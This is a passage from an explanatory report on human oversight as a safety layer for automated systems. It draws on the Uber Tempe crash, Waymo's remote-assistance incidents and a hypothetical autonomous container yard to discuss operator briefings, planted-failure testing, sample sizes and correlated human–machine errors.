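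More knowledge would probably not have changed this. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had travelled the route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. The collision shows that an operator can understand the system and still fail as a safeguard.

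NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. About five months before the collision, Uber had cut the number of operators from two per car to one. It recorded operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage. The checks it did make had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. NTSB also listed the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

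Because a person was behind the wheel, Uber's engineers could accept a car that paused before braking, but nobody had shown that the person would be watching. The NTSB cites research that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable automated system can make its operator less likely to catch the failures that do occur. If failures come at random, an operator who looks away a third of the time would also miss a third of them, even with perfect reactions.

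Anyone who writes "the operator will intervene" in a safety case should therefore give separate evidence that the operator is looking, that there is something to notice, and that enough time remains. It also helps to remove the operator from the argument and check what protection is left. In Tempe, this would have exposed a full second in which the car had recognised an emergency but nothing was going to apply the brakes.

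When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the pause and kept Volvo's braking switched on.

### Remote assistants

Uber at least acknowledged that its operator had a safety role, whereas robotaxi companies describe the people who help their cars remotely as advisers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The assistants answer questions that the vehicles send them, and the driving system can use or reject their answers. They don't watch the vehicles continuously.

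Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, rejects the idea that such people have no responsibility for safety. He imagines a tram driver who works two pedals at traffic lights, then changes the job one step at a time:

1. The driver moves to a remote control room with a video feed.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. Software makes most of the decisions, and the driver corrects its mistakes.
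4. The software needs the driver only when it is unsure what colour a light is.
5. The company changes the driver's job title to "remote assistant".

At every step, a person who wrongly presses "go" at a red light sends the tram into the junction. The last step changes only the person's title, and Koopman finds no point at which the person stops being responsible for safety.

Two Waymo incidents support him. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a more recent case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered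 "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled its software about a month earlier, during a federal investigation into vehicles passing school buses.

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey said that a vehicle will not follow dangerous advice, but his office thinks the school bus case casts doubt on this. The claim is reasonable where the vehicle can detect the danger itself, since it can reject advice to drive into an obstacle. But a vehicle requests help when it cannot settle a question alone, which is when it is least able to detect a wrong answer. In Austin, the vehicle had stopped correctly and drove on after the assistant's mistake.

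Two incidents are not enough to establish an error rate. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's staff how often assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how common bad advice is or how often vehicles reject it.

In the slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) accepts that remote assistants will remain in use and lists what remote assistance requires. The vehicle has to recognise that it is in difficulty, make itself safe and contact a skilled person, who needs the authority to act and time to understand the scene. He would hold assistants and their employers accountable only to the extent that they could have avoided contributing to the harm. Streetsblog USA published a related proposal that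 regulators should know exactly what a remote assistant can authorise and how quickly somebody can withdraw that power.

A software update could turn a yard's operator into a remote assistant without anyone there noticing. Suppose the update lets a stopped tractor display the question "Is the lane clear?" If the operator answers "yes", the tractor might still brake for people it detects, or it might treat the lane as empty. Even if it still brakes, the detector may miss someone in a cape, and the operator's answer is then the only protection. A company that regards the answer as mere advice has little reason to explain this to the operator.

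### From the control room back to the safety case

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. Uber trained them to expect this, but the knowledge did not reach the design of its software, which had no provision for it.

Operators did have a way to report events. A tablet in the car let them mark something unusual outside, odd behaviour by the system or a problem with the equipment, with one or two touches while the car was moving. NTSB pointed out that even this meant looking away from the road. In the yard, one button could save the last two minutes of video from all six tractors, and the operator could write the report once the tractors were safe. It might look like this:

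| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, place and tractor | 07:12, gate crossing, tractor 4 |
| Conditions | Heavy rain, floodlights on |
| What the operator saw | Three people in long capes. The tractor braked late for one of them. |
| What went normally | It braked as usual for the other two, and for a driver in a jacket. |
| What the operator did | Stopped all six tractors and called the duty engineer. |
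| Assumption that may be affected | People look like those in the test recordings. |
| Is it still going on? | Yes. The contractors are here until Friday. |

The report should also include the software version, which the system can add automatically. Operators should describe what they saw separately from what they think caused it. A report of "detector fault" could send an engineer to the wrong component if the problem is worn brakes.

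Operators can easily leave out the line about what went normally, but without it engineers can't tell how serious a failure is. A late stop for one of three people in capes is alarming, while a late stop for one in 3,000 may be no worse than the detector's usual performance. For the same reason, a report of people in capes is useful even on a day when every tractor brakes correctly.

The operator can stop the tractors without asking anyone, and the duty engineer can decide whether they stay stopped that morning. The larger decision, whether the assumption still holds, should belong to one named person who is responsible for the safety case and has the manufacturer's test results. The shift manager is a poor choice because their job is to keep containers moving. Until there is a decision, the company should treat the assumption as false. The safety case was supposed to show that the tractors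 are safe, so it would be strange to require evidence that they are dangerous.

The decision may be that the assumption still holds, that it holds only with a restriction such as a ban on capes, or that it is false. If it is false, the tractors can't run among people on foot until somebody repairs the argument. The operator who sent the report should hear the result and the reason, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

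SACE stops at deployment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated vehicles, calls for the argument to cover the system's whole life, including how valid its assumptions remain in use. It mentions a proposal by Fenn and others for "Operational Claim Points", marks in a safety argument that link it to a further argument about the system in operation. For the yard, an engineer could attach one to claim 1 and note what to measure, what result would cast doubt on the claim, and who has to act.

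The number of people the detector misses is an obvious measure for claim 1. At the rate the claim permits, the detector would miss about six people in 30 days. Chance alone would produce 11 or more misses in only about 4 per cent of 30-day periods, so 11 misses would be good evidence that the claim is false. But by then the detector would have put 11 people in danger. The count would also leave out any miss the operator didn't notice, unless somebody checked a sample of the video.

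Measuring the assumption is quicker, for example by counting crouching or half-hidden people weekly instead of monthly. With the miss rates invented for the yard, claim 1 fails at slightly more than three such people a day, so the company could act before the detector had missed anybody. A new version of the software can change that threshold by changing the detector's miss rate for crouching people.

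### When retraining makes experience out of date

Suppose the manufacturer responds to the reports by adding pictures of people in capes to the training data and retraining the detector. The new version may also respond differently to pictures without capes, because the same internal numbers contribute to every output.

A toy detector with only two such numbers shows the effect. It gives each picture a score, and reports a person if the score is at least 0.5:

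**score = a × (legs visible) + b × (head and shoulders visible)**

Each item in brackets is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Most training pictures show the whole person, and training pushes the score for those pictures towards 1, so a and b have to add up to about 1. When the developers add capes, which hide the legs, training raises b, and this forces a down.

| Picture | Score before (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) | Score after (a = 0.4, b = 0.6) |
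|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 1.0, found | 1.0, found |
| Person in a long cape | 0.3, missed | 0.6, found |
| Person behind a trailer, only legs visible | 0.7, found | 0.4, missed |

The detector no longer finds legs, even though nobody changed the pictures of them. A real network may have millions of these numbers and can often learn the new case without losing the old one, but only tests can show whether it has done so.

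An overall miss rate can hide the loss. In the ordinary week described earlier, the yard's detector missed 0.068 per cent of people overall. Suppose the new version misses 2 per cent of crouching or half-hidden people instead of 5, but 0.3 per cent of people under floodlights instead of 0.1. The overall rate improves to 0.056 per cent, so the manufacturer can truthfully announce a better detector, even though it misses three times as many people at night as before.

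An operator with two years in the control room will have learned, perhaps without being able to put it into words, that the tractors are dependable after dark. That belief was reasonable with the old version, but after the update it makes the operator less watchful at night, when more care is needed. A new recruit without that experience might do better. The operator is also unlikely to notice the change by watching, because at 18 night-time encounters a day, misses would go from about one every eight weeks to one every two or three weeks.

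Improvements can also create risks. After the Tempe crash, Uber's cars no longer paused before emergency braking. An operator used to the earlier cars would have had good reason to take over early, but operators who got used to the change might rely more on automatic braking. If a later version restored the pause, they might react too late.

The yard's operators therefore need a change briefing before their first shift with a new version. It might read:

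> From 06:00 on Monday, all six tractors will run version 8. It is worse than version 7 after dark, missing about three people in 1,000 instead of one. Tractors will keep to 10 km/h at night. If one goes faster, stop it. Version 8 is better at finding people who are crouching or half hidden, but keep closing the lane for repairs. It has not been tested with people carrying large loads, so stop the tractors near them, as before. What you have learned about who the tractors find easily may no longer be true. Report anything that surprises you, even if nobody was in danger.

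The bad news comes first because operators have to act on it. The improvement comes with an instruction to carry on as before, since an operator who hears that the detector is better at detecting crouching people may start leaving lanes open. To fill in the "worse" line, the manufacturer has to compare the two versions condition by condition, because a single accuracy figure is not enough. The video that operators saved with their reports is useful for this comparison, provided the developers keep some of it out of the training data. If a miss rate has got much worse, the right decision may be to reject the new version rather than brief operators on it.

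Gate staff and repair crews need the parts of the briefing that concern them. The company also has to make sure that an operator who returns from two weeks' leave knows how the tractors have changed. It could require each operator to read the current briefing before the control desk unlocks, and it may need to retest operators after a large change.

Other changes also warrant a briefing, such as new floodlights, a moved camera or an extra tractor. The hardest case would be a detector that went on learning while it worked. Adelard point out that assuring such a detector would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which they consider infeasible in most cases. Keeping its operators informed would also be difficult, because there would be no particular day on which to tell them that what they knew had changed.

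## Testing operators' understanding and counting on it in the argument

An operator can read the change briefing, unlock the control desk and still overlook a person in a cape. The yard company therefore has to test its operators and decide how much of its safety case may depend on the results. Operator credit is the share of risk reduction that a safety case attributes to operators. Claim 3 relies on full operator credit because it assumes the operator catches everybody the detector misses, but the only evidence for it is a written procedure and a training record.

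### From reciting the brief to catching a failure

The easiest test to run is recall. An examiner asks which four things the yard relies on and what to do when each one fails, then counts the correct answers. This identifies people who never read the brief. But an operator who writes "capes or ponchos" on an exam paper may still not notice a cape on a small, wet picture at seven in the morning. An operator can also pass with a serious gap in knowledge. Somebody who forgets only the line about crouching people scores 75 per cent, although crouching or half-hidden people account for most of the detector's misses.

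A better test asks operators to predict what a tractor will do and to say how they would respond.

| Situation | A good answer |
|---|---|
| A man carries a sheet of plywood across the lane. | Nobody has tested this. Stop the tractors near him. |
| A mechanic is kneeling behind a wheel, and the last tractor braked for him. | The next one will probably brake too, but the detector misses about one such person in 20. Close the lane. |
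| A driver in a jacket crosses 60 metres ahead, and the tractor doesn't react. | This is normal. The detector only has to find people within 25 metres. |

The plywood question is the most useful of the three because the brief doesn't mention plywood, so no one can answer it from memory alone. The examiner can ask the mechanic how many times in 100 the tractor would brake and compare the reply with the manufacturer's figures.

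Prediction tests overstate operators' understanding because a written question already points to the detail that matters. Showing a picture without a caption helps, but the operator still sees one picture instead of six and can look at it for as long as they like. Predicting a system well is also a different skill from catching its mistakes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-pricing experiments, the people who best predicted the model's answers were no better than others at noticing when it was wrong.

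The strongest test is to plant failures and see whether operators catch them. In a simulator, the trainer plays recordings on all six screens and edits some so that a tractor fails to brake, or so that somebody in a poncho walks through the gate. Most of the recordings should show nothing wrong. The trainer then records three things:

- **Hits:** the share of planted failures that the operator caught.
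- **False alarms:** the share of normal scenes in which the operator stopped a tractor.
- **Time to act:** the seconds between the first visible sign and the press of the button.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. An operator can catch every failure by stopping every tractor on sight, or avoid all false alarms by never pressing the button. Average times are especially misleading. An operator who takes two seconds on eight occasions and five seconds on two averages 2.6 seconds, which is within the three-second limit in claim 3, but is too late on two of the ten occasions. The trainer should count a late stop as a miss.

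### People who expect a failure

Trainees in a simulator know that something will go wrong, and they look for it. A recent experiment with programmers suggests how much people depend on a sign that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a series of tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In each task, the code was correct, had a defect that made a check fail visibly, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

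In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI said they checked less once it was doing a good job, and another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Reviewing code is very different from watching tractors, but a simulator that plants a failure every few minutes may keep trainees alert in the same way, and so overstate how well they would catch failures after a quiet week. Rare failures are also harder to catch, as the NTSB noted after the Tempe collision, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds that people detect less the longer they watch.

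Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants were often highly confident when they missed silent defects. Many had run checks, but these were too general to expose the problem. The yard company therefore can't replace a test with a confidence questionnaire or with a log showing that the operator clicked through all six cameras every minute.

Planting failures in live work makes operators less likely to expect them, but the company must never weaken the protection of a real person to do this. It could park one tractor, replace its camera feed with an edited recording, and have a second operator watch the real feeds until the test is over. Operators should know that such tests happen, but not when. They also need a firm instruction to treat every failure as real, because otherwise somebody may hesitate in an emergency, wondering if it is a drill.

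At one live test a week, an operator needs nearly seven months to complete 29, and by then the manufacturer may have changed the software. A reasonable compromise is to run many trials in the simulator and a few in live work, and compare the results. If an operator catches 95 per cent of planted failures in the simulator but only six out of ten on shift, the safety case should not use the simulator figure.

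### How many trials are enough

Suppose an operator catches every planted failure in a test. The company can't conclude that the operator catches everything, since a mediocre operator might have been lucky. Someone who really catches 90 per cent has a 0.9 chance of catching one failure and a 0.9 × 0.9 chance of catching two in a row. The test is long enough when such a run of luck has a chance of no more than 5 per cent:

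**(catch rate)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where n is the number of trials**

For a catch rate of 90 per cent, 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, so the operator needs 29 trials without a miss. The last column of the table gives the length of a test that allows one miss.

| Catch rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
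| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A short test fails many good operators. One who truly catches 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss, so the company would fail about three such operators in four. It will be tempted to let them try again, but repeated attempts also make it easier for weaker operators to pass. An operator who catches exactly 90 per cent has about a one in 20 chance of passing each time, and about a one in five chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company therefore has to fix the number of trials and permitted misses beforehand, and report every attempt.

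If five operators take six trials each and nobody misses, the company can pool the 30 trials to draw a conclusion about the group's average, but it can't conclude much about any one operator. A weak operator who catches only 70 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of getting through six trials without a miss, and will then be alone in the control room on some nights.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future failures. For example, if all twenty-nine trials use people in identical yellow capes, they test only whether operators notice yellow capes.

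Few safety analyses rest on tests this large. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a risk analysis of people working alongside AI in an industrial process, takes its human error rates from a database. It uses rates of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for errors connected with the human-system interface. Such figures can be a sensible starting point for familiar work. To justify an error rate of 1 per cent for its own operators using its own screens, a company would need 299 trials without an error.

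A test result also goes out of date. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how much human skill an organisation has to keep in reserve in case an automated checker stops working, and counts every departure of trained staff as a loss of that reserve. The yard company needs a new result for each new operator and after any large change to the detector. Regular tests can also reveal that an automated monitor has failed unnoticed.

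### Why the two miss rates don't simply multiply

In the ordinary week described earlier, the yard's detector missed 0.068 per cent of people. An engineer who knows the operator's catch rate might multiply the two chances of failure. At 200 encounters a day, this gives:

| Operator catches | People missed by both | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.068% | Once a week |
| 50% | 0.034% | Once in two weeks |
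| 90% | 0.0068% | Once in ten weeks |

An operator who catches 50 per cent of the detector's misses leaves five times as many people unprotected as one who catches 90 per cent. Safety therefore depends heavily on the operators' catch rate, which the yard has never measured.

Multiplication is correct only if the operator is as likely to see people the detector misses as to see anyone else. That is doubtful, because a mechanic half hidden behind a wheel is hard for both the operator and the detector to see. The next table applies invented operator catch rates for each condition to the detector's misses.

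| Condition | Share of all people | Detector misses | Operator catches | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright people by day | 90% | 0.009% | 95% | 0.0005% |
| People under floodlights | 9% | 0.009% | 80% | 0.0018% |
| Crouching or half-hidden people | 1% | 0.050% | 40% | 0.0300% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **0.068%** | **93% of all people** | **0.032%** |

A test with an ordinary mix of people would give this operator a catch rate of 93 per cent. Multiplying the operator's miss rate by the detector's would then put the share of people missed by both at about 0.005 per cent. The true figure is nearly seven times higher, because the operator catches only about half of the people the detector misses. To avoid this error, the company should plant failures in the same proportions as the detector's own, so that nearly three-quarters of the people in the test are crouching or half hidden.

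Misses do cluster like this in real detectors. In the developers' own tests of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, Borg and colleagues recorded 191 missed pedestrians, 169 of them in the 778 pictures where something partly hid the person. The detector missed 22 per cent of these partly hidden pedestrians, compared with 0.14 per cent of pedestrians overall.

The operator and the detector can also make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared difficulty. The yard's operator looks through the same cameras as the detector, so a greasy lens can hide a person from both. The operator may also stop looking carefully because the detector is usually right. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls this kind of correlated error the most dangerous, and argues that evaluations should measure the chance that person and machine together detect a problem, instead of testing each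 alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected results from seven medical studies that made that measurement. In each, clinicians judged a case alone, then saw an AI's answer, then gave a final decision.

The largest involved 21 endoscopists, a real AI tool and 504 video clips of possible growths in the bowel. Its counts show how far a person's general accuracy can overstate their value as a safeguard:

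- Working alone, the endoscopists were right in 77 per cent of all readings.
- In the readings that the AI got wrong, they had been right alone in 52 per cent.
- After they saw the AI's wrong answer, they were right in 42 per cent.

The drop from 77 to 52 per cent occurs because the person and the AI tend to have difficulty with the same readings. Both were wrong at first in 13.0 per cent of readings, about twice the 6.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The further drop to 42 per cent comes from people giving up correct answers.

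A smaller study in the same collection had a different result. Seven orthopaedic surgeons looked for spinal fractures with a real AI tool, and their errors hardly overlapped with the AI's more than they would by chance. The surgeons ended up right in 55 of the 64 readings that the AI got wrong. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) also found that people and image classifiers make partly different mistakes, so an ideal pairing of the two would beat any pairing of two machines. A person can therefore be a valuable second check, but the yard company can't tell how valuable from medical studies.

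### The dispute over operator credit

Some researchers think that safety cases and laws should rely very little on human supervisors. The classic argument is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they would need to step in when it fails. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adds that an AI model set to one task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise report, and a person who trusts the model is badly placed to notice the omission.

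Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that people cannot do what most of the policies ask. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed about three times as many as were correct. American judges often override the advice of risk-assessment software, but this typically makes decisions worse. Green also argues that oversight rules do harm because they make flawed systems look safe and let vendors and policymakers escape responsibility.

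Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that responsibility may fall on the nearest person, leaving clinicians legally liable for errors they have little control over.

Defenders of oversight accept much of this evidence but blame the way organisations set up the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a safety layer that somebody has to design. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and people can notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene effectively, they need authority, skill and an action that is still possible at that moment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly describes work design as a critical but overlooked part of oversight.

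Gaube and colleagues concede that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring, and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They applied a template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they usefully identified a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Their evidence is limited, though, because they did not measure whether anyone then caught more errors.

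Recent experiments partly support both sides. In Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three. In the other four, the AI was initially more accurate than the clinicians, and their final decisions were less accurate than its answers. The conditions were favourable, because every clinician had to study each case before seeing the AI's answer. However, the programmers who overlooked silent defects readily recognised faulty code when they saw a check fail, which supports the defenders' emphasis on information.

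Much of Green's evidence concerns people who decide whether to follow a prediction they can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The yard's operator can see the person in the lane. The operator can only add stops, so a wrong decision to stop wastes minutes, while a judge's wrong override can put somebody in jail. But having an operator can still make the yard more dangerous if the company accepts a weaker detector or a higher speed because somebody is watching.

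If defenders of operator oversight blame every failure on bad design, no failure can count as evidence against oversight. An operating organisation can avoid this problem by stating in advance what the operator will catch, in which conditions and how quickly, and then testing those claims. Until it has done so, it is safer to follow the critics and give oversight no credit in the safety argument.

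On this basis, claim 3 should get no credit for the operator catching a missed person within three seconds. Spotting capes at the gate is a better candidate for credit, because the sign is visible and the operator has minutes to act and the authority to stop the tractors. Even there, 29 successes in 29 realistic trials would justify a credit of 90 per cent, not 100. Nor should a company blame an operator for missing a catch rate that its tests have never shown to be achievable.

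### Studying the work around the machine

A catch rate measured in a quiet simulator is weak evidence of the catch rate in a control room where the telephone rings and the shift manager complains about delays. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examined how often assurance projects study such surroundings, by reviewing 22 demonstration projects from a University of York programme in fields including healthcare, shipping, farming and mining. Only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

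That project, ASSIST, adapted an AI platform, first piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The researchers observed and interviewed people at work, using a model called SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) to examine how the parts of a work system affect one another: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. In the yard, this approach might reveal that the operator also answers the gate telephone, or that repair crews don't radio because the channel is always busy.

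Other projects considered people in narrower ways. Many consulted stakeholders, and a few used hazard analyses that cover interactions between parts of a system. One project called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car, but Preston and colleagues thought it still concentrated on the technology. They also could not tell whether the list of hazards in a project on fruit-picking robots covered the whole system.

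One in 22 doesn't measure how many systems are unsafe. The projects had different aims, one concerned a satellite, and the reviewers later judged them by a standard that the projects had not set themselves. But these were research projects about assurance, with more reason than most companies to look at the surrounding work, so an assessor shouldn't assume that an ordinary operating organisation has looked at it.

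### Questions for an assessor

In Adler and Klaes's scheme, the operating company makes its own claims about safety at its site, so the assessor can question it directly, as well as the manufacturer. The assessor can draw several questions from Gaube and colleagues' preconditions, and others from the eight human-factors principles in the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare*, which include workload, automation bias and training. Adelard say that a company may have to reduce a system's autonomy if its operators can't keep adequate control, so the assessor should ask what the company would change after a bad result.

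| Question | An answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Which claims in the safety case depend on an operator, and what did the operators say when you showed them? | "They have all had the training." |
| How much operator credit do you take, and what risk remains if you set it to zero? | "We used a standard figure for human error." |
| For each assumption an operator watches, what would they see, and how long would they have? | "They would notice something unusual." |
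| How many failures did you plant, of what kinds, and how many did each operator miss? | "Everybody passed." |
| How often did operators stop a tractor when nothing was wrong? | "We didn't count that." |
| How many of their responses came too late? | "The average was under three seconds." |
| Did they know that a failure was coming, and how did they do in live work? | "We only test in the simulator." |
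| When do the detector and the operator both fail? | "They are independent, so we multiplied the rates." |
| What else does the operator do on the busiest shift? | "Nothing, according to the job description." |
| What happened to the last operator who stopped a tractor needlessly? | "We had a word about productivity." |
| Who has joined since the last test, and which software version did you use for it? | "The certificates are valid for three years." |
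| What would you change if operators failed the test? | "We would retrain them." |
| If an operator misses somebody, who is responsible? | "The operator." |
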